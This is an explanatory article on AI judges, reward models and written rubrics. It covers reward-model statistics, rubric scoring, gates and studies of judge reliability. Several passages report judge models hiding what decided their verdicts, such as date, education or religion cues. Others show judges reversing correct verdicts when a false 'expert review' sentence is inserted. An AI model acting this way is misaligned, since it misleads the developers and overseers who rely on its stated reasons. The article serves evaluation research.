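# Interpretable, editable and evolvable evaluation criteria for AI judges

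## AI judges, reward models and written criteria

An AI judge is a model that scores or compares the outputs of other AI models. Developers use judges to test chatbots before release, to pick the best of several answers, and to train language models (the kind of system behind a chatbot). In training, the language model writes answers, the judge scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The trained model therefore drifts towards whatever standard the judge applies.

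Some tasks don't need an AI judge. A program can compare the answer to an arithmetic problem with the known result, or run a piece of code against tests. Training on such checks is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Open-ended tasks have no comparable check. According to the survey *The Rules of the Game* (2026), a good research report covers the question, draws on reliable sources, keeps to the facts and reads clearly. Two good reports on the same question may hardly share a sentence. Conversation is even harder to judge. In *GrowLoop*, a technical report from Alibaba's mapping company Amap, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2026) argue that when two listeners disagree about whether a reply sounds natural, neither is wrong. They had three experts rate 712 chatbot replies as fatal, poor or good, and all three agreed on only 364 (51.1%).

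Training requires far more judgements than people can supply, so a model has to do the judging instead. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used sets of about 20,000 prompts and sampled 16 answers to each prompt, so one pass through a set requires about 320,000 scores.

That model needs a standard. A developer can train the standard into the judge's weights, the numbers that determine what the model computes, or give the judge a written standard along with each response it scores.

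### A standard stored in weights

A reward model outputs a score, which developers use to rank responses or to train another model. The usual kind learns its standard end to end from preference pairs, each made up of two responses to the same prompt and a label for the one people preferred. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes how such a model is usually built. Engineers attach a small layer to a language model that turns its internal representation of the whole text into a single score. They then adjust the weights until the scores agree with the labels as closely as possible.

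What "agree" means comes from the Bradley–Terry model, a piece of statistics for paired comparisons that also serves to rate sports teams. It gives every item a hidden strength p and sets the probability that item A beats item B at p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). Writing each strength as an exponential, p = e^r, turns this into

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

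where σ, the sigmoid function, squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Suppose the reward model gives response A a score of 2.0 and response B a score of 0.5. The difference is 1.5, and σ(1.5) is about 0.82, so the model predicts that people will prefer A about 82 times in 100. The penalty in training is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice people actually made. If they chose A, the penalty is 0.20; if they chose B, it is 1.70, and the weights move further. Averaged over the whole dataset, the procedure amounts to logistic regression on score differences, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, points out.

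The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Adding 100 to both leaves every prediction unchanged, so a score of 2.0 by itself doesn't show whether a response is good or bad. *From Approximation to Emergence* therefore recommends testing a reward model by how often it picks the preferred response in pairs outside its training data, how well its probabilities match observed frequencies, and what happens when another model trains on it.

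The labels also don't record the annotators' reasons. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes a case from OpenAI in which some annotators, ranking replies to users who had mentioned self-harm, favoured replies that gave the phone number of a US suicide hotline, which is useless to someone in another country. A reward model trained on such labels can learn this preference along with the annotators' other preferences, and its weights contain no separate rule that an engineer could delete. The usual remedy is to collect new labels and retrain the model. Lin and colleagues object that retraining may replace a known bias with an unknown one. This is plausible, but they infer it from how training works and not from measurements.

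### A standard stored in text

The alternative is to use a rubric, a written set of scoring criteria of the kind used in schools. In *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) require four things of a rubric: its criteria are stated in ordinary language, they are explicitly related to each other, they divide into independent units, and different evaluators can check each unit and get the same result. Chen and colleagues call a rubric analytic if its criteria ask for a grade on a scale (how clear is the answer?) and atomic if they ask for a yes or no (does the answer mention the dosage?). In education, a single overall grade counts as a "holistic rubric", but they treat it as a forerunner of rubrics.

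A judge model is a language model that scores or compares the outputs of other models. It becomes a rubric judge when it receives a rubric R together with the prompt x and the response y. In the common arrangement the judge gives each criterion j a score c between 0 and 1, and a weighted average yields the total:

$$S_R(x, y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j \, c_j(x, y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Suppose a user asks whether ibuprofen is safe to take with a blood-pressure tablet, and the rubric has four yes/no criteria: the answer mentions a possible interaction (essential, weight 1.0), suggests asking a pharmacist (important, 0.7), names an alternative painkiller (optional, 0.3), and avoids telling the user to stop the prescribed tablet (pitfall, 0.9). Gunjal and colleagues used these weights for these four categories. An answer that meets only the first and last criteria scores (1.0 + 0.9) / 2.9, or about 0.66.

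Now suppose the same judge model scores the same answer with a different rubric, written for a voice assistant, whose only criterion is that the answer takes no more than two sentences. The answer is five paragraphs long, so its score drops from middling to 0, although the judge's weights haven't changed. It is therefore best to think of the evaluator as a fixed judge model plus a rubric, so that one model with two rubrics counts as two evaluators.

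A written rubric does not fully specify the standard, because what counts as "clear" or "empathetic" still depends on the model that applies it. Lin and colleagues gave the same rubric to two judge models and compared their final scores with human experts' labels on 200 responses. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview agreed with the experts on 86.0% of the responses and Claude Opus 4.6 on 83.6%. The gap is small, and Lin and colleagues had tuned the rubric on those same responses.

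A prompt that only asks a language model to rate an answer from 1 to 10 is also text, but it leaves the standard in the model's weights because it does not describe what earns a 7. *The Rules of the Game* distinguishes the rubric, which is the standard, from the judge model, which applies it, and the reward model, which outputs a score based on a standard contained in its parameters. Many systems mix these categories. Some developers use written criteria to produce training data for a reward model, and generative reward models write out reasoning or their own criteria before giving a verdict.

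### Rubrics for one prompt and rubrics for many

The ibuprofen rubric is prompt-specific, meaning it can't be used for any other question. Gunjal and colleagues had a language model use reference answers to write a rubric of this kind, with 7 to 20 criteria, for each prompt in their medical and scientific datasets. Physicians wrote the criteria for HealthBench, a 2025 test of medical chatbots. According to Chen and colleagues, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations.

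A reusable rubric applies to a whole class of prompts. The one in *GrowLoop* first checks a casual conversation for disqualifying faults, such as a safety breach, which set the score to 0, and then scores it on 18 dimensions. A constitution, a short list of principles meant to govern a model's behaviour whatever the user asks, is more general still. A model specification, the document in which a company sets out how its models should behave, belongs in the same group. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, express this relation in probability notation. A constitution is a distribution over criteria before anyone has seen the prompt, P(R), and a prompt-specific rubric is a draw from the distribution given the prompt, P(R | x), with rubrics for a domain such as medicine in between. They use the notation to describe constitutions and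 rubrics as one kind of object at different levels of generality, and do not claim that every system carries out a Bayesian calculation.

Constitutions may not fully meet the requirement that different evaluators reach the same result. A principle such as "choose the response that is less harmful", which Mu and colleagues quote as typical, leaves the judge model to decide what harm is, so different judges could reach different results.

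There is some evidence that specific criteria work better in training. When Gunjal and colleagues replaced their prompt-specific rubrics with one fixed list for all prompts, the trained model did worse, which they attribute to criteria too general to capture what each prompt required. But the fixed list was crude, with items such as "response is concise" all weighted equally, so the result is stronger evidence against that list than against reusable rubrics in general. A person can also read a reusable rubric, an advantage that benchmark scores don't measure. Prompt-specific rubrics for 20,000 prompts, at 7 to 20 criteria each, would contain 140,000 to 400,000 criteria, too many for anyone to check, let alone revise.

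### From constitutions to rubric rewards

Anthropic made the first prominent attempt to guide training with written principles. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) observed that training on human feedback typically takes tens of thousands of preference labels, and that nobody can summarise the preferences expressed in so many labels. They replaced the labels about harmfulness with about ten principles. In the first stage, a model criticised its own answers using a principle and rewrote them, and a second model was trained on the rewritten answers. In the next stage, a model picked the better of two answers according to a principle. The researchers combined these choices with human labels about helpfulness to train a preference model, another name for a reward model, which supplied the scores for the final round of training.

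The constitution's written principles shaped the judge's weights only once, through the training labels. Changing a principle afterwards had no effect on scores until someone regenerated the comparisons and trained another preference model.

Rubric-scored judges for evaluation appeared soon after. Chen and colleagues name G-Eval and MT-Bench, both from 2023, as important early examples. G-Eval had a language model score text on separate qualities. MT-Bench had one give an overall grade, which is holistic under their scheme and so only partly a rubric.

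Mu and colleagues took the further step of feeding rule-by-rule verdicts straight into training. There was a precedent in Sparrow, an earlier dialogue system whose developers trained a second reward model to detect violations of rules, but that had required more than 14,000 conversations with human annotations. At OpenAI, Mu and colleagues broke their safety policy down into yes/no propositions, for instance that the reply contains a short apology, or that it uses judgemental language about the user. A grader model estimated the probability that each proposition was true of a given reply. The reward was then

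$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{reward model}} + \sum_i w_i \, \phi_i$$

where each φ is one of these probabilities or a combination of several, and an ordinary reward model continued to score helpfulness. On a measure that combines safety with usefulness the trained model reached 97.1. A baseline with human safety labels reached 91.7. A model trained for helpfulness alone reached 95.8, so against that comparison the gain was modest. The rules themselves needed only 518 replies with hand labels, which the researchers used to tune the grader's instructions.

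Unlike Bai and colleagues, they did not put the rules through a reward model first because, they said, some of the specification can get lost in the process. Part of the standard was still not text, since an algorithm fitted the weights w to synthetic comparisons. The method also depended heavily on the grader: the smallest model they tried judged the propositions correctly 43.8% of the time and the largest 93.6%. Criteria work only as well as the model applying them, which may partly explain why rubric methods spread when they did.

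Research in this area increased from 2025. Gunjal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on prompt-specific rubrics and reported a relative gain of up to 31% on HealthBench over training on a judge's 1-to-10 rating alone. The gain was 7% on a multiple-choice science test. HealthBench also scores answers with rubrics, which favours a model trained on them, so the 7% figure is probably the better guide to how much rubric training helps on other tasks. Neither figure compares rubrics with a learned reward model.

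The surveys of 2026 show how fast the approach has grown since. Shan and Shao tabulate 19 methods and date 17 of them to 2025 or 2026. They were looking for rubric methods, though, and a count of papers does not show how much of the training inside large laboratories uses them. *The Rules of the Game*, which has not been peer reviewed, lists four ways to produce a rubric. A model can write one directly from the prompt, derive one from the contrast between a better and a worse response, revise a draft over several rounds, or keep rewriting the criteria as the model being trained changes. Chen and colleagues describe a progression in which rubrics begin as evaluation tools, then become rewards, and from 2026 are generated and revised by AI systems themselves. The periods overlap, and the scheme works better as a list of uses than as a strict sequence. Chen and colleagues also report that machine-written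 rubrics can be markedly worse and that judges favour their own outputs.

### Five properties of a judge

Papers have begun to compare AI judges on qualities other than accuracy. *GrowLoop* gives short definitions of five such properties and uses them to compare competing methods in a table of ticks and crosses. Its own system starts with 50 conversations that experts have rated. Language models propose criteria that might explain the ratings, apply them, and revise them where the resulting scores differ from the experts'. The target is human-likeness in conversation, and the last of the five properties reflects that. That property draws on the philosopher Michael Polanyi's idea of tacit knowledge, which is that people know more than they can tell.

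| Property | Wording in *GrowLoop* | The question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretable | "judge outputs rationale" | Does the judge write down reasons for its verdict? |
| Dimensional | "scores on individual dimensions" | Can a reader see how a response did on each quality separately? |
| Editable | "rules can be modified by human" | Can a person change the standard by changing the text? |
| Evolvable | "auto-updates on new failure modes" | Do the rules change by themselves when models start to fail in new ways? |
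| Tacit-aware | "criteria externalized from human intuition" | Do the criteria come from standards that people apply without having put them into words? |

The definitions are loose in places. A judge meets the first by producing a rationale, even if the rationale doesn't identify what determined the verdict. The third requires that a person can change the rules, but not that the verdicts change accordingly. The properties also belong to different parts of the system. Reasons and separate scores are part of a judge's output, so a single verdict is enough to check for them. Editability depends on the rules and how the judge uses them. Whether a judge evolves depends on whether the surrounding system detects failures and rewrites the criteria, so a rubric file alone does not qualify. Tacit-awareness depends on where the criteria came from. If an expert wrote down from memory the same 18 dimensions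 that Lin and colleagues extracted from ratings, the two rubrics would give identical scores, but only the extracted one would count as tacit-aware.

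## Interpretable criteria and the reasons a judge gives

Lin and colleagues call a judge interpretable if it writes a rationale, meaning reasons for its verdict. This is the weakest of four senses of the word. The second, stronger sense requires that people can see the criteria the judge uses. The third, stronger still, requires that a known rule computes the verdict from the judge's scores on those criteria. The fourth and strongest requires a faithful rationale, one that names the factors that actually influenced the verdict.

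### One verdict, four grades

Suppose someone asks a chatbot why bread goes stale, and a judge gives the answer 8 out of 10 with the comment "accurate and easy to follow". This judge meets the lowest grade of interpretability because it has written a rationale. But a reader can't tell from the comment what an answer needs to score 8, or whether advice on storing bread would have raised the score to 9. A generative reward model such as RM-R1 writes out its reasoning before it chooses between two responses, so it meets the lowest grade as easily as a rubric judge does.

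Now the developer gives the judge three criteria: the answer names the right cause, uses plain language and says how to store bread. The judge again returns an 8 with a comment. The developer can see the criteria, but the model still produces the 8 in a single step, so the judge may have weighed them in any proportion or ignored one.

To close that gap, the developer asks the judge for a yes or no on each criterion and has a program add up the points: 5 for the cause, 3 for plain language and 2 for storage. The answer gets yes, yes and no, so it scores 8, and anyone can see that it lost 2 points on storage. *RubricRAG* (Dhole, 2026) scores medical answers this way. Dhole objects that single scores rarely show which requirements an answer missed or how to improve the system that wrote it. A total computed from the criteria meets that objection, but a separate overall grade given alongside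 criterion scores may not, because those scores may account for only part of the grade.

A judge can still give the wrong reasons for a computed verdict. Suppose a line above the answer states that a professional baker wrote it. The judge marks "plain language" as met and explains that the sentences are short. When the developer deletes that line and reruns the judge, it marks the criterion as not met, and the total drops to 5. The criteria were visible, the arithmetic was correct and the sentences were short, but the verdict depended on the line about the baker, which a faithful rationale would have mentioned.

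Faithfulness does not require meeting the lower grades, since a judge without a rubric could in principle name the true causes of its verdict. It ranks highest because it concerns why the judge reached its verdict, while the other grades concern the judge's instructions and output.

None of this requires looking inside the network, which is what researchers in mechanistic interpretability do. They record a network's activations (the numbers it computes between input and output) and look for patterns in them, or alter them to see what changes. For example, judges sometimes reverse their choice when two responses swap places. According to *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), simple classifiers trained on activations can predict these reversals in four judge models before the verdict appears, though this does not show that the judges use the signal the classifiers detect. In *Opening LLM Judges* (2026),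 similar classifiers were right more often than the judges' stated verdicts on all eight benchmarks, by about 12 percentage points on average. An engineer could use such a classifier to flag doubtful verdicts, but it does not put a standard into words. A rubric does, though it does not make the network's internal workings any easier to understand.

### From reasons to repairs

Developers want reasons from a judge because they hope to find and fix its errors by reading them. That hope rests on four premises:

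1. The judge writes reasons for its verdict.
2. Those reasons are the ones that moved the verdict.
3. A reader can tell when a reason is bad.
4. Someone can change whatever produced the bad reason, and the verdicts change with it.

Any current language model can write reasons for its judgments. Editing a judge's rules repairs it only if its judgments change as intended, which is a separate question from whether its reasons are true.

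Whether readers can spot a bad reason is less certain. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested 14 judge models that handle both images and text, showing them answers with and without an explanation. Plausible explanations made 12 of them more likely to accept an answer; the exceptions were Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna. This is weak evidence about people who read a judge's rationales, because the readers were models and the explanations argued for answers instead of verdicts. But training produces far too many rationales for people to read, so another model would have to check nearly all of them.

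The argument depends most on the premise that the reasons a judge gives are the ones that determined its verdict. If that premise is false, a developer can spend a week rewriting a criterion that had no effect on the verdict.

Asking a judge whether its reasons are real only produces more text to verify, so the usual test is to change one factor, hold everything else fixed, and see whether the decision changes and whether the reasons mention the factor. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) use this test to define an "unverbalized bias" in *Biases in the Blind Spot*. For each input, they generate one version that emphasizes a factor and another that removes or downplays it. Among the inputs where the two versions get different decisions, the factor is an unverbalized bias if significantly more go one way than the other and the model cites the factor as a reason no more than 30% of the time.

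They applied the definition to seven models from 2025 that made hiring, loan and university admissions decisions. These tasks resemble judging because the model accepts or rejects a text. In one example, two versions of a loan application differed only in a sentence about religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one, citing debts that were too high for the applicant's income, and approved the other, citing creditworthiness that outweighed the same debts. Each rationale looks sound on its own. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but it cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped.

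The effects were small, though, and the models often cited the factors that influenced them. Of the factor-model combinations that did not qualify as unverbalized biases, 83% were excluded because the model had cited the factor.

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) instead tests whether an explanation helps a reader predict how the same model will answer a follow-up question. This is closer to what developers need, since they read a judge's reasons to anticipate its next error.

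### Labels that move verdicts

Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, ran the change-one-factor test on six judge models that compare two responses: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3 70B. They used 100 pairs of answers from ELI5, a collection of plain-language explanations by Reddit users, and 100 pairs of stories from LitBench, a creative-writing benchmark. They labeled each response with a sentence of invented information, for instance that response 1 dated from 2025 and response 2 from 1950, then swapped the labels and ran the judge again. The responses and their order stayed the same, so a judge that considers only the text of the responses should give the same verdict both times. Other labels gave the response's source (an expert, a human, a language model or unknown) or the author's age, gender, ethnicity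 or education.

The verdict shift rate measures how far the labels move the choice. Marioriyad and colleagues define it as the share of verdicts that change when the labels swap, but their tables report a net figure. For dates it is

$$\text{VSR} = P(\text{picks response 1} \mid \text{new, old}) - P(\text{picks response 1} \mid \text{old, new})$$

If a judge picks response 1 in 65 of 100 pairs when that response has the new date and in 35 when it has the old one, the rate is 30 percentage points. At least 30 verdicts changed, since changes in opposite directions cancel out. The cue acknowledgment rate is the share of all rationales that mention the label, and the total includes rationales for verdicts that the swap did not change.

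For five of the judges the date labels gave these results:

| Judge | ELI5: shift towards "new" (points) | ELI5: rationales that mention the date | LitBench: shift towards "new" (points) | LitBench: rationales that mention the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30 | 0% | 16 | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13 | 0% | 9 | 1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37 | 46% | 31 | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 32 | 57% | 29 | 5% |
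| Llama 3 70B | 37 | 0% | 14 | 0% |

Claude 3 Haiku had the largest date effect on the stories, 71 points, and never mentioned the date on either dataset.

At least 30 of GPT-4o's 100 ELI5 verdicts changed with the dates, but none of its rationales mentioned a date, so for those pairs the rationales left out something that decided the outcome. A judge that takes the date into account should give it as a reason, even if the shift itself can be defended. A 1950 explanation of a scientific question may well be out of date, though that defence hardly applies to short stories.

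Qwen3-235B's 57% acknowledgment rate is harder to interpret, because the figures do not show whether the date decided the verdicts whose rationales mention it. A mention also doesn't prove influence. The same model mentioned the author's ethnicity in 46% of its ELI5 rationales, although the ethnicity labels shifted its choices by only 3 points. It may have been repeating what was in the prompt. A high acknowledgment rate is therefore poor evidence that rationales are faithful, though a rate near zero combined with a large shift is good evidence that they are unfaithful.

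The effects of the other labels varied. Calling one author educated and the other uneducated shifted Qwen3-235B's judgments by 74 points on the stories, and 13% of its rationales mentioned education. On ELI5, GPT-4o shifted by 7 points towards a human author over an unknown source and by 18 points towards an expert, and again its rationales didn't mention the labels. Gender labels had little effect on any judge, and no rationale mentioned them. Averaged over all labels and judges, the shift was about 18 points on ELI5 and 23 on LitBench, where quality is more a matter of taste, yet the share of rationales that mentioned the label was 10% on ELI5 and only 2% on LitBench.

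The design made faithful reasons somewhat unlikely. The prompt asked for the choice first and a brief reason second. A language model writes from left to right, so the written reason could not have influenced the choice, though it might have if it had come first. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) describes judges that reason first, in which the model states its decision in prose and the verdict only repeats it. The reader can then trace the verdict to the prose, but still doesn't know what led to the decision stated there.

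### Newer judges

All six of those models came out in 2024 or 2025, and developers have since released much stronger ones. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and two open-weight models, Qwen3-235B and GPT-OSS-120B. The judges had to decide whether an AI agent had completed a task, and they had tools for reading its files, querying its databases and running code. Brown and colleagues recorded each judge's verdict, then ran the judge again with one added sentence claiming that a domain expert had reviewed the work and confidently reached the opposite conclusion. This sentence overturned up to 40% of the initially correct verdicts, depending on the judge and the dataset. Even a casual remark from a reviewer who had only skimmed the work overturned about one in ten.

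In one case the agent had to move 200 rows into a new database. The judge confirmed that all 200 had arrived, then deferred to the supposed expert and failed the agent. In 67% of Sonnet's harmful reversals and 75% of Opus's, the judge likewise stated the right conclusion and then gave the opposite verdict. The open-weight judges more often invented evidence or stopped looking too early.

A reader could catch the contradiction in the database case but could not have done so with GPT-4o's rationales about the dates, so the newer judges' reasons may be more useful in this respect. But Brown and colleagues used a panel of three models, one of them Opus 4.7 itself, to classify the reversals, and they did not measure how often a rationale named the expert's note as its reason. There is therefore good evidence that 2026 judges still give way to such cues, but no rate of acknowledgment to compare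 with the older figures.

Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models...*, offer a better measure, though they applied it to models that answer questions and not to judges. They gave 15 open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, information about a user's preferences, such as political leanings. They counted how often the answer followed the preference (the cue-following rate, CFR) and, among those answers, how often the model's reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer (the verbalized commitment rate, VCR). The share of all cases in which a model followed the preference without recording the decision is then

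$$\text{UAR} = \text{CFR} \times (1 - \text{VCR})$$

If half the answers follow the preference and 40% of those record the decision, the unverbalized adoption rate is 0.5 × 0.6, or 30%. Unlike the cue acknowledgment rate, this rate does not count a passing mention as disclosure, and it excludes cases where the cue had no effect.

All 15 models recorded the decision less often when the preference came through a tool than when it was in the user's message. They also recorded it less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material such as emails. The experiments did not test judges, but if judges behave the same way, a judge that infers an author's status from the writing style would disclose even less than one that is given the status as a label in the prompt.

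### Criteria without evidence

A rubric might be expected to keep a judge's attention on the text. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested this with five small open-weight judges of 7 to 9 billion parameters and 1,000 comparisons of summaries. Since nobody can list everything that might move a verdict, they tested a weaker property, cue invariance. With X for the texts, C for irrelevant cues such as labels, and r for the verdict, a judge is cue-invariant if

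$$\Pr(r \mid X, C) = \Pr(r \mid X)$$

and if measurable features of its explanation stay the same too. The property is necessary for a reliable rationale but not sufficient, because a judge could ignore every label and still misreport what in the text moved it.

In most comparisons, both summaries were paraphrases by the same language model, so they differed little in quality. Two human annotators judged a sample of 100 pairs and called 94 and 92 of them ties. The judges saw the pairs without labels, with labels attributing one summary to a language model and the other to a traditional summarising program, with those labels swapped, and with an uninformative badge. In a fifth condition, they saw the swapped labels first and then the correct ones.

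Tapwal and colleagues compared three formats. In the direct format, the judge gave a verdict and a short explanation. The criteria format added four criteria: accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. In the evidence-first format, which they call Proof-Before-Preference, the judge wrote notes on each criterion with quotations from the texts. It could not change the notes afterwards and had to score both summaries from them alone.

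When labels appeared, the share of the five judges' verdicts favouring the summary labelled as a language model's rose by 29 to 51 percentage points in the direct format, 55 to 71 points in the criteria format, and at most 1 point in the evidence-first format. After the researchers corrected the swapped labels, the judges changed 76% to 85% of their verdicts in the direct format, about as many in the criteria format, and 5% to 22% in the evidence-first format.

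The criteria format also did worst when the researchers padded one summary with redundant words. Between 48% and 70% of its explanations then presented the padding as a merit, compared with 30% to 55% in the direct format. A word like "completeness" may let the judge justify favoring length. If so, visible criteria can make a rationale more persuasive while the verdict becomes less stable.

The experiment's weaknesses affect the evidence-first result most. In that format, the judges answered "tie" in 82% to 94% of the comparisons without labels. That was usually right for these pairs, but labels have little chance to shift the verdicts of a judge that nearly always answers "tie", and the label tests do not show whether the format can pick out the better of two unequal summaries. The judges also did not simply follow the labels. In the direct format, Gemma-2-9B chose summary 1 in 540 of 1,000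 comparisons without labels, in all 1,000 with the correct labels, and in 800 with the labels swapped, even though the swapped labels should have steered it away from summary 1. Tapwal and colleagues report no confidence intervals. Their evidence-first format also changed several things at once, so the quotations may not explain all of its effect.

### Checking the reasons against the response

A rationale can be useful even if it is not faithful. If a judge's rationale for a low score is that an answer about ibuprofen never suggests asking a pharmacist, a reader can check whether that is true, even if the omission did not cause the low score. Appeal courts similarly review a judge's written reasons without access to the judge's motives.

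This is a good reply when the question is whether a particular verdict was justified, but it does not help a developer who wants to know what the judge will do next or which rule to change. Checking also catches invented claims more easily than selective ones, because there is usually something true to say for either of two decent responses. Both of Claude Sonnet 4's rationales about the loan cited the applicant's real debts and would have passed a check against the application. The problem was visible only when the two rationales were compared.

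Quotations make a judge's reasons easier to check because a program can search the response for the quoted words. *SoK* (2026), a review of methods for grading legal answers, proposes a rubric judge in which code checks the model's quotations and computes the total score. A quotation that fails the check counts as a system error, and the candidate loses no marks for it, which is sensible because the judge made the mistake.

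Finding a quoted passage in the text shows only that the passage exists. Someone still has to decide whether it satisfies the criterion, and when the problem is an omission, there is no passage to quote. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) addresses part of this by assigning each checklist item a type of evidence: a sentence, a paragraph, a feature of the whole document, or, for some criteria, only weak support from the text. For that last group, the reader has little to rely on except the model's judgment.

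Requiring evidence also does not reliably keep stronger judges to what they find. When Brown and colleagues required Claude Sonnet 4.6 to derive each task's requirements and cite a specific observation for each, the false note still overturned 16% of its correct verdicts, down from 18%. A single line telling the judge not to defer to earlier reviews reduced this to 5%. But it also reduced the share of wrong verdicts that the note corrected, from 30% to 12%. The line was written for this particular cue, so it would probably help less against an unexpected one. *Beyond What They Say* (2026), which tested models that answer questions about images, also found that asking for evidence first gave no consistent protection.

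Where the judge goes wrong may explain the contrast with Tapwal and colleagues' near-perfect result. Sonnet usually had the right evidence already but departed from it in its verdict, so asking for more evidence did not address that error. If code computed the verdict from the criterion scores, the model could no longer override its findings at the end, although the note could still sway the scores. Brown and colleagues did not try computing the verdict this way.

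## Scoring on separate dimensions

In dimensional scoring, the judge scores each criterion or quality separately before anyone totals the scores. A program needs these scores to compute a verdict. When the judge compares two responses, it can instead name a winner on each quality.

With separate scores for accuracy, tone and length, a developer can find out whether a chatbot's emails are getting wordier by averaging the length scores. A single score with a comment is not dimensional, even if the comment mentions several qualities. The judge may mention length for one email and ignore it for the next, so the developer can't use the comments on a thousand emails to track wordiness.

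Separate scores can also reveal faults in the judge. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) presents an open-source toolkit for rubric judges and tries it on 100 synthetic chatbot conversations with labels for six criteria. Gemini 3 Flash, used as the judge, recognised 70% of the replies that were too brief but only 14% of those that were too wordy. This weakness was not visible in its overall scores, which ranked the conversations well.

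Developers can also feed the failed criteria back to the system that produced the response. In another of Rao and Callison-Burch's experiments, a small model wrote peer reviews of ten scientific papers from a one-line instruction and scored 0.47 out of 1. Another model rewrote the instruction using the list of failed criteria, and the score rose to 0.85, close to the 0.82 achieved with an expert's instruction. With a different grader, the score rose from 0.58 to 0.74. Rao and Callison-Burch didn't test rewriting the instruction from a single overall score and a comment, so the experiment doesn't show how much the separate scores contributed.

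### Weights, penalties and gates

*Autorubric* extends the usual weighted average with negative weights for faults. If v is the judge's score on a criterion, from 0 to 1, w is its weight, and W₊ is the sum of the positive weights, then

$$\text{score} = \operatorname{clip}_{[0,1]}\left(\frac{\sum_j w_j v_j}{W_+}\right)$$

where clip turns any result below 0 into 0 and any result above 1 into 1. If a rubric contains only penalties, the score starts at 1 and each fault lowers it.

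In the ibuprofen rubric, an answer earned 0.9 for not telling the user to stop the prescribed tablet. A developer could instead give that advice a weight of −0.9. A useless but harmless answer scores 0.9 / 2.9, or 0.31, under the original rubric and 0 under the new one. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) treats the two forms as interchangeable, which is right for ranking answers to one question as long as clipping doesn't turn a difference into a tie. But the choice matters if someone sets a pass mark or averages scores over many questions.

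Now suppose a judge scores two replies to a customer from 1 to 5 on accuracy, tone and length:

| | Accuracy (weight 0.5) | Tone (weight 0.3) | Length (weight 0.2) | Weighted total | Total if A has a fatal fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 5 | 4 | 2 | 4.1 | 0 |
| Response B | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

Response A wins by 0.1 because its extra point for accuracy adds 0.5, while the two points it loses on length subtract only 0.4. Making up for weakness on one criterion with strength on another is called compensation. How much one criterion can compensate for another depends on the weights. Here, one point of accuracy counts as much as two and a half points of length, and moving 0.05 of weight from accuracy to length would put B ahead. Compensation can also hide failures. A response that scores 3 for accuracy and 5 for both tone and length totals 4.0, the same as B, although it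 may contain mistakes that B doesn't.

For some faults no compensation is acceptable. Suppose response A also gives the customer another customer's home address. The reply is as accurate, polite and long-winded as before, so none of its three scores changes. A gate deals with such cases by multiplying the total by 0 if the response has a fatal fault:

$$S_{\text{gated}} = S \times \prod_k (1 - f_k)$$

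where f is 1 if the judge finds fatal fault k and 0 otherwise. The rubric in *GrowLoop* works this way. Under the gate, A scores 0 and B wins. A penalty in the *Autorubric* formula has the same effect if it is at least as large as all the positive weights together, because then no combination of strengths can raise the score above 0.

However, a gate magnifies the judge's mistakes. If the judge misjudges A's tone by one point, the total changes by 0.3, but if it wrongly finds a fatal fault, the total falls by 4.1. This matters most for rare faults. Suppose one response in 100 has a fatal fault, and the judge catches 90% of those but also flags 3% of the sound responses. Out of 10,000 responses, it sets 387 to zero, and 297 of those, about three in four, are sound. Gates therefore work better for faults that a judge can recognise reliably, such as a leaked address, than for vague ones such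 as condescension.

### Overall grades and criterion scores

When a judge also gives an overall grade of its own, schematic adherence measures how much of that grade its criterion scores explain. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, introduced the measure. They used Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user questions on which a judge compares each model's answer with a baseline answer. For each pair, the judge rated which answer was better on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, considered how much each criterion should count for the question, and gave an overall verdict. They converted all six ratings to a scale of 1 to 5 and looked for the weights β that best reproduce the overall verdict o from the criterion scores f:

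$$o_i = \beta_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{5} \beta_j f_{ij} + \epsilon_i$$

The remainder ε is the part of the verdict that the criteria can't account for. R² is the share of the variation in the verdicts that the fitted weights reproduce. It is 1 if the verdict is exactly a weighted sum of the scores, and 0 if the scores don't help predict it. A second version of the regression adds the squares of the scores and the products of pairs of scores, in case the judge combines criteria in a more complicated way. Schematic adherence is the higher of the two R² values.

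| Judge | R², weighted sum | R², with squares and products |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 0.37–0.38 | 0.39–0.40 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 0.26 | 0.29 |
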